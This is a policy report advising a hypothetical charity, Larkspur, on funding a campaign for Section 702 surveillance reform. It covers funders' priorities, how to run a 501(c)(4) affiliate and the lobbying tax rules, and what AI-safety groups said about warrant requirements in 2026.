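SFF's past grants are less encouraging than its criteria. In 2025, Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million, several times the $2 million to $4 million that SFF had expected. But according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, only $1.11 million of the $34.33 million total went to applications that targeted freedom alone, while $10.71 million went to those that targeted both freedom and fairness. The Freedom evaluators' largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research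 Institute, which works to stop superintelligence.

A separate tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, put AI's share of the money at 86 percent. The published list of recommendations includes many frontier-risk organizations but no civil liberties group comparable to EFF or the American Civil Liberties Union, though perhaps none applied. The Freedom Track became SFF's largest in 2026, at $31.2 million, but that figure also shows only who recommended the grants, not what they were for.

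The Future of Life Institute, which is both a funder and an advocacy group, asked in 2024 for proposals to reduce concentration of power caused by AI. Manifund counts eight grants from the institute for 2025, worth $7.08 million. The institute now accepts unsolicited requests only through a program for people who make digital media about AI safety. That program's current priorities include loss of control and AI companies' "race-to-replace", but not surveillance, so Larkspur would probably need an invitation to apply.

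The EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* mainly aims to reduce catastrophic risks, and its page lists advocacy among the ways to do so. A minority of grants can go to other neglected effects of advanced AI, such as digital sentience. The page doesn't mention power concentration or civil liberties. The fund's grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, which could pay for a court brief or a report but not for the whole surveillance project.

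Some smaller funders explicitly name power concentration. The GTR AI Safety Fund lists it alongside loss of control and cybersecurity. A German investor launched the fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, and it prefers to support individuals and young organizations.

| Funder | Is power concentration in scope? | Are privacy or civil liberties in scope? | Is there a way to apply? |
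|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | If the harm could be catastrophic | Not for their own sake in the AI governance call | The call has closed; current grantees can contact their grant investigator |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes | Yes, it names privacy | Yes, at any time |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, in its 2024 call | Not among its current priorities | Only for digital media |
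| Transformative AI Fund | Not named | Not named | Yes, at any time |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Yes | Not named | Yes, at any time |

Larkspur could also look beyond catastrophic-risk funders. In October 2025, Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, announced a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its members include Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. Humanity AI's priorities include democracy and security, so a proposal about government power over citizens would fit without having to mention extinction. Its size makes it a serious alternative, though its broad interest in democracy doesn't guarantee that it would fund work on Section 702.

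The Human Rights Foundation runs a fund for AI and individual rights. Its grants support work that exposes how authoritarian regimes use AI and helps activists resist those regimes, according to the foundation's *HRF's AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026). A campaign to change American law would fit poorly with that focus.

Any of these funders might act too slowly. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, and Congress could decide on Section 702 within weeks. SFF's Speculation Grants are faster, and most organizations have the money within a month of approval. About 40 people can each approve these grants from a personal budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund can sometimes pay within days. For the December defense bill, though, the most useful money is general support that Larkspur already has.

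### How funding narrows a group's agenda

Funding can affect whether a group speaks about surveillance in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

Funders screen applications, and this effect is the easiest to document because they publish their criteria. Screening can explain why a frontier-risk organization has no surveillance program, since a program needs staff and a budget, but not why a group with unrestricted money doesn't publish a statement or sign a letter.

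Catastrophic-risk funders also restrict grants, and Coefficient Giving's higher bar for general support probably means more groups get money tied to particular projects. But unrestricted money is common. SFF labeled the 2025 grants on its published list as general support, for a whole organization or for a named program within one. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, $25.6 million in general support over three years. Anyone who blames restrictions for a particular group's silence should therefore be able to identify the relevant clause in its grant agreement.

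Grantees may also worry about renewal. A director can stay quiet about surveillance without any funder asking, and neither the grant agreement nor the funder's emails would show it. The incentive to stay quiet is strongest for a group that has a short grant and gets most of its money from one funder. It is weaker for a research group like Epoch AI, for which Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years. If fear of losing a renewal were the main cause of silence, groups with several funders or long grants should speak about surveillance more often than similar groups without them.

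Funders sometimes react to what grantees say. In October 2026, SFF withdrew the unpaid part of a grant recommendation to one researcher over public statements that it found "objectionable" and contrary to its values. Other grantees could reasonably conclude that public statements can cost them money, but the case gives them little reason to think that SFF, which lists privacy among its own aims, would punish a position on search warrants.

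Finally, funders select founders, and Coefficient Giving now does this deliberately and on a large scale. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (December 2025), Muehlhauser described finding people to start new organizations and persuading them to take Coefficient Giving's money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders, Project Tailwind. *About Project Tailwind* says that Coefficient Giving also uses talent scouts and offers a bounty for successful referrals. It automatically filters out proposals that are "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI", according to a Coefficient Giving page for applicants.

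An organization founded this way may never discuss surveillance, only because its founder thinks other problems are more important. Offering it a longer or less restricted grant would not change this, so an observer could use such an offer to distinguish selection from fear of losing a renewal. Founders also have influence. Muehlhauser wrote that new projects are reshaped around their founders' strengths and views, and Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* invites proposals that aren't on its list if they could do more to reduce catastrophic risks.

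Selection is probably the most powerful of the four over the long run, because it determines which organizations exist. It is also the hardest to criticize as censorship, because a donor who thinks AI could kill billions of people has every right to look for founders who agree, and a civil liberties donor would do the same. Selection becomes a problem when one adviser directs more than half of the money, because that adviser's view of what matters can become the view of most of the field.

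In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied similar effects in an older movement, examining foundation grants to the American civil rights movement. Foundations mostly reacted to protest already under way, and they favored moderate, professionally run organizations. Their money helped channel the movement into professional forms. This looks more like funders selecting moderate groups than bribing radicals to be quiet.

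In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis describes an earlier case of more direct pressure. She argues that the Garland Fund, a foundation, used its money in the 1920s to steer the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organization, away from its campaign against racial violence and toward education. The NAACP already had its own priority and needed the foundation's money, so this case is closer to what people fear about grant renewals.

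Frontier-risk organizations differ from both cases because many of them began with help from the funders they now depend on. A better comparison may be Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007), on the certification of wood from well-managed forests. Bartley found that foundations helped build a new field of organizations around certification and drew other groups into it, rather than only moderating existing environmental groups. Coefficient Giving's search for founders is much more like this than like the Garland Fund's pressure on the NAACP.

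Encode is closer to the movements that Jenkins and Eckert studied, since it began among students and attracted large grants later. In 2025, SFF recommended $516,000 in general support for Encode, nearly all of it from Freedom Track evaluators. On paper, that grant left Encode free to campaign on surveillance.

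## Setting up and running a 501(c)(4) affiliate

If Larkspur wants to lobby more than its own limits allow, it can form an affiliated 501(c)(4) organization, here called Larkspur Action. The affiliate could lobby for the Government Surveillance Reform Act all year without using any of the charity's lobbying allowance. But its donors would get no tax deduction, and private foundations could not pay for its lobbying.

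The Supreme Court described this pairing in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). A group that planned to lobby heavily sued because the IRS would not let it collect tax-deductible gifts. As Chung explains, the Court held that Congress had only declined to subsidize the group's lobbying and had not stopped it from speaking. The group could lobby as a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate charity. The Court understood the IRS to require only that the two be separately incorporated and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying.

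### When Larkspur would need one

Larkspur doesn't need an affiliate for the surveillance project alone. The original plan exceeds the charity's overall limit by $40,000, which would cost it $10,000 in tax, and the redesigned plan avoids that tax. Larkspur Action could take over the excess, but it would have to raise $40,000 in nondeductible gifts. Wealthy donors would lose up to $14,000 in tax savings, and Larkspur would also pay for a second set of accounts, a second tax return and a lawyer.

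A larger campaign could put Larkspur's exemption at risk. At its present size, Larkspur would lose the exemption if, over four years, it spent an average of more than $450,000 a year on all lobbying or $112,500 a year on grassroots lobbying. It would probably reach the grassroots threshold first, since advertising in a few states could cost more than $112,500.

| Larkspur's aim | Better choice |
|---|---|
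| Sign coalition letters and endorse the bill on its website | The charity alone |
| Run the $400,000 project once | The charity, using the redesigned plan |
| Spend $200,000 every year on advertisements asking people to call their senators | An affiliate |
| Add a permanent surveillance lobbyist without cutting frontier AI lobbying | An affiliate, if the cost exceeds the $80,000 left in the charity's allowance |
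| Endorse senators who support warrants | An affiliate, because the charity may not do this at all |
| Influence the December 2026 defense bill | The charity, because the affiliate would probably have no money in time |

### Forming the organization

The legal work is fairly quick. Larkspur's lawyer would incorporate Larkspur Action as a nonprofit corporation under state law, with its own bylaws, directors, taxpayer number and bank account. The new organization must notify the IRS within 60 days on Form 8976, a short online form with a $50 fee. It can start work without waiting for approval. It may apply for formal recognition on Form 1024-A. The law doesn't require this, but it could reassure a cautious donor.

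Larkspur Action would file its own annual tax return. It might have to register with states before asking their residents for money, and with Congress if its staff lobby enough. Once it normally takes in more than $100,000 a year, its fundraising appeals must tell donors that their gifts are not deductible as charitable contributions.

The two organizations may share directors, and Larkspur's board could even appoint the whole board of Larkspur Action. Larkspur Action's lobbying still wouldn't count toward Larkspur's limit, because the rule that combines the lobbying limits of charities under common control doesn't apply to a charity and a 501(c)(4) organization.

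Identical boards would keep the two organizations working toward the same goals, but the same people would be on both sides of every contract between them. If Larkspur undercharged the affiliate for office space, no director would have a clear duty to only one side. A sensible compromise would be for the boards to share a majority of their directors, with at least one independent director on each board to review dealings between the two organizations. The boards should hold separate meetings and keep separate minutes, though the meetings can be back to back in the same room.

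### Sharing staff and offices

Larkspur Action may not need any employees of its own at first. It can pay the charity for part of its employees' time under a written cost-sharing agreement. The agreement should state what the two organizations share, how they will divide each cost, and when the affiliate must pay.

Suppose Larkspur's policy director costs the charity $150,000 a year in pay and benefits and spends a tenth of their working hours on the affiliate, Larkspur Action. The affiliate owes the charity $15,000 for that time, plus a share of rent, software and accounting. If those cost $20,000 per employee, a tenth is $2,000, which brings the total to $17,000.

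This calculation depends on time records. Employees should record their hours as they work, separating the charity's work from the affiliate's and lobbying from everything else. An auditor has little reason to believe hours reconstructed from memory months later. Some meetings are hard to divide, such as when the policy director presents the charity's research to a Senate aide and then asks for a vote on the bill. The safest course is to charge the whole meeting to Larkspur Action.

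The affiliate may overpay the charity, since a 501(c)(4) organization can give money to a charity, but the charity must not undercharge the affiliate. Chung points out that the IRS may treat a charity as lobbying if it makes a grant, or a loan on favorable terms, to an organization that lobbies. If Larkspur never collects the $17,000, it has in effect made a grant to a lobbying group. If it collects the money a year late without interest, it has made a loan on favorable terms. Larkspur Action should therefore pay monthly or pay a deposit in advance.

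A charity can easily miss small subsidies to its affiliate. Its mailing list has a market price, and so does the time its web designer spends on the affiliate's site. A new affiliate with little money will be tempted to use these for free until its fundraising improves. If the affiliate only lobbies, the subsidy usually uses up some of the charity's lobbying allowance. If the affiliate also supports a candidate, the charity may have paid for campaigning, which could end its tax exemption. The charity could also owe a tax of 10 percent of the amount, and another 100 percent if it doesn't correct the payment in time.

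### Sharing a name and a website

Larkspur and Larkspur Action have names similar enough for supporters to recognize the connection and for reporters to confuse the two. Every article, email and press release should therefore identify the organization that issued it. Each organization should have its own social media accounts and preferably its own website. If they share a site, the affiliate should pay for its part, and readers should be able to tell at once which organization's page they are on.

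The charity may link to its affiliate. Chung reports that in 2008 the IRS told its agents not to pursue cases over a link from a charity's website to the home page of a related 501(c)(4) organization. The instruction doesn't cover a link directly to an endorsement. If Larkspur Action endorsed a senator in October 2028 and an employee reposted the endorsement from the charity's account, the charity could break the campaign ban.

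A director who runs both organizations needs to be similarly careful. They can endorse the senator as president of Larkspur Action, at one of its events and during hours it pays for. They should not repeat the endorsement at the charity's research conference.

### What the charity may give its affiliate

Larkspur may give money to Larkspur Action, but this rarely allows more lobbying. Unless Larkspur restricts the grant to a non-lobbying project, Larkspur Action's lobbying counts as Larkspur's own, up to the size of the grant.

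Suppose Larkspur gives the affiliate an unrestricted $100,000, and the affiliate then spends $90,000 on grassroots lobbying and $30,000 on direct lobbying:

| | Charity's own lobbying | Counted because of the grant | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying | $220,000 | $10,000 | $230,000 | No separate limit |
| Grassroots lobbying | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| All lobbying | $220,000 | $100,000 | $320,000 | $300,000 |

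Larkspur would owe $5,000 in tax, a quarter of the $20,000 by which it exceeded its overall limit. It would avoid tax only on the other $20,000 of lobbying, which the affiliate must have paid for with money from other sources.

A controlled grant for research would not use any of the charity's allowance. But Larkspur can already do research itself with deductible gifts, so it would have little reason to send the money to its affiliate, Larkspur Action, which therefore needs its own donors.

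### Lobbying and elections

Lobbying can be Larkspur Action's only activity, as long as it furthers the organization's social welfare purpose. The affiliate could spend its whole budget asking Congress to require warrants.

A 501(c)(4) affiliate may also support or oppose candidates, provided this is not its primary activity. The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) organization that lobbied Congress on AI safety until 2025, endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety, according to Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director. Americans for Responsible Innovation has set up a PAC, which filed a report with the Federal Election Commission on June 10, before New York's June 23 election (ARI PAC, 2026).

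No fixed percentage defines a primary activity. The IRS considers how an organization uses its money, staff, volunteers and buildings, and what each activity is for. In 2013 it proposed clearer rules, then abandoned them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred it from spending money on new ones. In a 2024 case about a health care organization, a federal appeals court applied a test that may be stricter, under which a 501(c)(4) organization cannot have any substantial purpose outside social welfare. Chung notes that the two tests may differ little in practice, but a cautious affiliate would keep its election spending well below half of its budget.

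A 501(c)(4) organization that spends money on elections may also owe a 21 percent tax on either that spending or its net investment income, whichever is smaller. If Larkspur Action spent $20,000 supporting a senator and earned $3,000 in bank interest, it would owe a little over $600. The tax also applies to attempts to influence appointments, so a campaign against a nominee for Director of National Intelligence could trigger it. Larkspur Action could avoid the tax by paying for this work from a separate political fund, which would have to register with and report to the IRS.

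### Who learns the donors' names

A 501(c)(4) organization reports to the IRS the size of each large gift it receives, generally those of $5,000 or more. Since 2020 it has not had to report the donors' names, though it must keep them and show them to the IRS on request. A public charity reports the names of its large donors, but the IRS removes them from the public copy.

For most purposes, a donor who wants to avoid publicity gains little by choosing the affiliate, because the public would not see their name on either organization's tax return. Only private foundations have to disclose their own donors publicly.

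Donors' names can still become public. Foundations list their grants on their tax returns, including any grant to Larkspur Action. A 501(c)(4) organization that pays for election advertisements may have to name people who gave money for that purpose. Larkspur Action should not promise complete secrecy, especially to a donor who wants to help defeat a particular senator.

### What a $10,000 gift costs

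Two changes that took effect in 2026 reduced the value of the charitable deduction to rich donors. These donors can deduct only the part of their yearly giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their adjusted gross income. Donors in the 37 percent tax bracket also save at most 35 cents for each dollar they deduct.

The table shows what a cash gift costs a donor in that bracket who itemizes deductions. It leaves out state taxes, which would make giving to the charity cheaper in some states.

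| Donor's income and other giving | Net cost of $10,000 to Larkspur | Net cost of $10,000 to Larkspur Action |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, with other gifts of at least $5,000 | $6,500 | $10,000 |
| $1 million, with no other gifts | $8,250 | $10,000 |
| $2 million, with no other gifts | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A donor with $1 million of income can't deduct the first $5,000 of their giving. If they have already given that much elsewhere, the whole $10,000 gift to Larkspur is deductible and saves them $3,500. If it is their only gift, they can deduct $5,000 and save $1,750. A donor with $2 million of income can't deduct the first $10,000, so a single $10,000 gift saves them no tax and costs the same either way.

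The first donor in the table could give Larkspur $10,000 or Larkspur Action $6,500 for the same personal cost. Giving to the affiliate makes sense only if they think a dollar there does at least one and a half times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. That could well be true if the charity has used up its lobbying allowance, but it is unlikely if the charity still has $80,000 of allowance and no money to spend on lobbying.

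Losing the deduction matters much less to small donors than to the wealthy donors who supply most of the money in AI safety. Most Americans don't itemize, and in 2026 those who don't can deduct only $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple. A supporter who sends Larkspur Action $50 loses a few dollars of tax savings at most.

### How much each side spends on lobbying

People who urge donors to support 501(c)(4) groups have compared more than $100 million in AI industry lobbying in 2025 with $310,000 from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which they called the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). By those figures, the industry spent more than 300 times as much.

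The industry figure is reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025. Companies report their total federal lobbying spending but don't break it down by issue, so any figure for AI alone is partly an estimate. Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying* gives 2025 totals of $10.1 million for Microsoft and $15.7 million for Lockheed Martin, and both companies lobby on many issues besides AI.

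The $310,000 comes from a single group, so the comparison understates the other side's spending. The Center for AI Policy reported spending $531,720 on lobbying between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2025, or about $350,000 a year, according to Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying disclosures. If a dozen groups had each spent that much, they would have reported $4.2 million a year, and industry would still have outspent them by about 31 to 1. Truthout found that groups working on AI risk, civil rights and democracy typically report low six figures or less.

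Disclosed lobbying is also only part of what a campaign costs. The Center for AI Policy reported $74,165 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2025, when its minimum budget was about $400,000 a quarter. It spent most of its money on the research, events, press work and organizing that supported its lobbyists. Companies have similar costs that don't appear in their disclosures.

There is a similar imbalance in the number of lobbyists. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Most of those 3,500 represented companies. The count includes anyone who reported AI as an issue even once. The Center for AI Policy had three registered lobbyists, including its executive director.

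AI companies don't all lobby for the same policies, so the industry's total lobbying spending overstates how much money opposes frontier-risk organizations. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, partly on export controls and AI safety standards, which many of these organizations also support. But Anthropic has commercial interests to protect, and it spent more than six times as much in those six months as the Center for AI Policy reported in a year and a half.

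The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now part of Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's funders and also lobbies. It filed two lobbying reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1. Neither report lists a subject, so it would be wrong to add the money to the AI safety total.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy had the legal freedom that Larkspur Action would have, but it closed for lack of money. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had ten employees, including former congressional staff, and two full-time lobbyists to cover all of Congress. It wanted mandatory outside audits of the most advanced AI models and a government office that could block a model if the audit was inadequate.

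The group did a lot for its size. In a public fundraising appeal in May 2025, Green-Lowe said it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, and that offices had accepted its edits to three bills. None of the bills passed. He declined to name the offices because that would have broken Washington custom, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its employees. Its staff announced the shutdown in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year, about 93 percent of it for staff, and had $150,000 left. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure checks after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders turned it down. The group said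 it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to restart.

The group's tax status made it harder to replace lost donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) organizations. Another donor had promised money to a companion charity, but the IRS had not yet approved the charity. Manifund could offer only a small amount, because charities have limited room to support groups that lobby. But tax status doesn't explain why the donors left, because the group had the same status in 2024, when it raised money easily.

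The funders gave Green-Lowe other reasons. Some said they had more promising options, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the group was not a good use of money. Green-Lowe later said donors had called other organizations more cost-effective but "couldn't or wouldn't say" how they measured this.

He came to believe that funders had put too much weight on a co-founder's departure in the spring of 2024. He also argued that grantmaking teams had too many former researchers and too few people with political experience, so they undervalued lobbying. The first explanation fits the timing only loosely, because money kept coming in for some time after the co-founder left. The second could explain a general preference for research but not a sudden drop in support for one group.

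The group also had internal problems. Much of the original team quit soon after it hired its first professionals, and a former employee later acknowledged that it had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. These problems might reasonably have worried funders, particularly since a clumsy lobbyist can damage relationships that other AI safety groups need.

Readers of the appeal suggested two less flattering motives. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage of links between AI safety groups and their donors might have scared off prominent donors, but didn't know whether it had affected the group's funders. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down. That reader wasn't confident of this and mentioned a counterexample, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had still funded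 the Center for AI Policy.

The funders have not published their assessments, so outsiders cannot be sure why they withdrew. Most likely they lost confidence in this particular group, fairly or not. They had not ruled out 501(c)(4) organizations altogether. Open Philanthropy, for example, had recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. The case is weak evidence that funders oppose lobbying, and it is no evidence of their views on surveillance, because the group campaigned for audits of AI models. It is much better evidence that a 501(c)(4) organization has few other sources of money once its main funders leave. Green-Lowe said the group asked the public for money only as a last resort.

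### An affiliate with the same funders

Larkspur Action could easily end up in the same position. Its director would probably start by asking the charity's existing supporters for money. If the Coefficient Giving Action Fund supplied most of it, the affiliate could lobby without limit but would depend on the same adviser as before. Setting up an affiliate would not change the view of a funder that considered search warrants a distraction from catastrophic risk.

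Some money comes from outside this circle, such as the $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that supports AI regulation, but a company would bring its own interests. Civil liberties donors and a large number of small supporters would suit a surveillance campaign better. Larkspur's director should ask them for two years of pledges before incorporating, because without any pledges Larkspur Action could not afford to use its right to lobby on surveillance.

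Even then, the affiliate could help indirectly. Suppose Larkspur's existing funders would pay only for lobbying on frontier AI. Larkspur Action could take over the $220,000 of frontier AI lobbying the charity now does, leaving the charity's whole $300,000 allowance free for other issues. The charity could then do all of its planned surveillance lobbying except for $15,000 of advertisements, which would still put it over its grassroots limit. The charity would need unrestricted money to pay for the campaign and a board willing to spend it on surveillance.

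## Comparing what groups said about surveillance in 2026

At least four frontier-risk organizations asked Congress in 2026 to limit government surveillance of Americans. They include a charity and 501(c)(4) organizations, and one had received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving. Several similar groups did not join them, but the two sets of groups do not clearly differ in legal form or funding.

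Some public statements commit a group to much more than others. A group can state a general principle, such as that AI should respect privacy, without objecting to anything the FBI does. It can analyze a dispute without taking a side on the law, but it does take a side when it asks Congress for a specific change or endorses a bill. A sustained campaign also requires staff and money for months or years.

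### Endorsing the surveillance bill

Americans for Responsible Innovation took the most detailed position. On August 20 its policy analyst Allie Maloney called the Government Surveillance Reform Act "the best reauthorization vehicle" for the surveillance law and urged Congress to pass it.

Maloney first argued that Congress did not have to choose between a hurried renewal and losing the program, because collection could continue until March 2027 despite the lapse. Maloney wanted Congress to use that time to add a warrant requirement.

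Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the warrantless searches with an interactive exercise. The reader is investigating an imaginary American, Bob Smith, but has no warrant to get his messages from a phone or email company, so the reader searches the Section 702 database instead.

Maloney also relies on the *Hasbajrami* case. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the database is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting the messages, and sent the case back to the district court. The district judge then required a warrant, relying on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to search it. The surveillance court has disagreed, so Maloney wants Congress to write the warrant requirement into law.

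The phone comparison fits better than the tax-return comparison that defenders of warrantless searches use, but it isn't exact. Police who seize a phone may not yet read anything on it, while intelligence analysts may already read a foreign target's messages, including those an American wrote.

Maloney argues that AI has made the reform more urgent because few rules govern how agencies use AI for domestic surveillance. A warrant requirement might solve only part of that problem. If it applied when an analyst searched for a particular American, it might not cover a model that sorted through the whole database without targeting anyone, depending on how the law defined a search.

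The group had already made a similar request to Congress. In a June 18 letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), 14 organizations asked the leaders of the House Judiciary and Intelligence Committees to require warrants for access to Americans' messages and to close the data broker loophole. Americans for Responsible Innovation was the only frontier-risk organization among them. On the group's behalf, Rocco announced this letter and a matching one to Senate leaders in *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*.

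That letter was direct lobbying. It is less clear whether the group's paid lobbyists have asked for votes on the Government Surveillance Reform Act itself. According to Legis1, Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026. The group worked on legislation including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes websites remove intimate images posted without consent, and AI provisions in spending bills. None of the bills Legis1 lists concerned surveillance.

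The group's legal form let it send the June letter without counting the cost against any limit. Its legal form mattered less for the August article, which a charity that had made the 501(h) election could also have published.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's donors include the field's largest funder. In March 2026, the group's web page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* listed Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals as supporters. The group said there that it took no money from for-profit companies or foreign donors and ran independently of its donors. According to Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, the $3 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2024 was for general support over two years and was not tied to a particular AI project.

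So a group can take Coefficient Giving's money and still endorse a surveillance bill. Coefficient Giving may not have wanted the endorsement or paid for it, though. Americans for Responsible Innovation had other donors who might have welcomed it, including Omidyar Network, which is part of the Humanity AI group of foundations and its effort to protect democracy.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that former congressman Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also helps lead Public First Action, whose only disclosed donor is Anthropic. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance. The two nonprofits are separate, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's ban on corporate money would rule out a gift from Anthropic, so its connection to the company is through Carson rather than a grant.

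### General principles and a specific request

The Future of Life Institute made a much vaguer statement and a fairly specific one within about two weeks. On March 4 it published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that its coalition had agreed on at a meeting in New Orleans in late January. The meeting was four weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline, so the principles were not a response to it.

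The declaration does not contain the word "surveillance". The closest principle, headed "Liberty", reads: "AI must not curtail individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association." Another principle would give people power over their personal data, including rights to see, correct and delete it. The preamble mentions risks to civil liberties and privacy, but attributes them to companies racing to replace people with AI.

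Someone who supports warrantless searches of the Section 702 database could accept all of these principles. They could argue that a search for a foreign plot does not curtail anyone's liberty, and that the data principle is about AI companies rather than the FBI. The section on concentrated power also deals mostly with companies, although one principle opposes deciding AI's role in society by "unilateral corporate or government decree". Signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles.

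General wording made it easier to assemble an unusual coalition. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) names supporters of the declaration including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and several unions. The institute was spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign about AI in five states, so it had the money for a surveillance campaign but had chosen a different subject.

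On March 19 the institute signed a letter that went further, organized by the Project On Government Oversight and the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. In the letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), the 133 signatories urged congressional leaders not to renew Section 702 without closing the data broker loophole. Closing it would require agencies to get a judge's approval before buying information that they would otherwise need a court order to seize.

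Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, another AI advocacy group, also signed the letter. Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026), which announced the letter, listed the Future of Life Institute among a few prominent signers. By signing, the institute went further on surveillance than the Pro-Human AI Declaration alone would suggest.

At least two of the declaration's supporters, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, also signed the March letter. They would presumably have accepted stronger words about surveillance in the declaration, but some of its other supporters might not have.

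The signers of the March letter did not ask for a warrant requirement for searches of the Section 702 database, and they mentioned several suitable bills without choosing one. By signing, the Future of Life Institute and Encode therefore supported a specific reform but did not endorse the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not sign in March, but by August it had asked for more than those two groups had.

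The Future of Life Institute is a charity, so signing the letter counted as lobbying under the tax rules, though it cost almost nothing. The institute had lobbied before, and congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* puts its disclosed payments to the law firm Dentons for lobbying on AI policy at about $450,000 through March 2026. Most of its wealth came from a very large gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, so it depends less on other funders than most AI safety groups do.

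Encode is a 501(c)(4) organization, according to congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*, and has received grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Encode AI (2025) reported spending $50,000 on federal lobbying from April to June 2025, on proposals about the reliability of military AI, weapons of mass destruction, intimate images and states' power to regulate AI. It did not list a surveillance bill, but this was months before the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions. When Encode signed the March letter, it addressed a subject missing from that report.

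### Reporting the dispute without taking a side on the law

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the Pentagon dispute in March 2026. It also reported that OpenAI had amended its own Pentagon contract to prohibit domestic surveillance, and that skeptics thought the vague wording might still allow it.

The newsletter took some controversial positions. It said that some of the restrictions Hegseth announced were beyond his department's authority, criticized Anthropic for weakening its safety commitments, and warned of "a race to the bottom" among AI companies. But it analyzed the dispute without taking a position on surveillance law, and did not discuss Section 702 or whether agencies should be free to buy Americans' data. This is only one edition, and the organization may have discussed the law elsewhere.

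Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google took a clearer position in court. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes the brief they filed in their personal capacities to support Anthropic, in which they wrote that today's AI systems "should not be available for domestic mass surveillance of the American people". More than 30 former defense officials and technology policy leaders also asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic.

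Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, names no frontier-risk organization among the letter's signers, but it names only some of them.

### Groups missing from the letters

Five other frontier-risk organizations were not among the signers of the March or June letters:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying affiliate
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
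- ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence
- PauseAI US, which wants to pause development of the most powerful models
- Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety bills, especially in the states

They also did not sign a letter that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) sent on August 18, but neither did any other frontier-risk organization. The 20 signers described themselves as advocates for civil rights and marginalized communities, and they wrote about harm that had already happened. One example was Xiaoxing Xi, an Asian American academic. The FBI allegedly searched for his messages in the Section 702 database and later arrested him at gunpoint, but the Justice Department dropped the case. Another example was the Pentagon's purchase of location data about users of a Muslim prayer app. The organizers had little reason to ask a group that works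 on superintelligence to sign.

Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) counts 27 signers on the November 12 letter against putting a Section 702 renewal in the defense bill, but names only five, including Demand Progress. EPIC's *Congress Should Wait Until 2027 to Renew Surveillance Law, Privacy Groups Say* names four more. None of these nine is a frontier-risk organization, but the two accounts don't name the other 18 signers, so they can't establish whether one signed.

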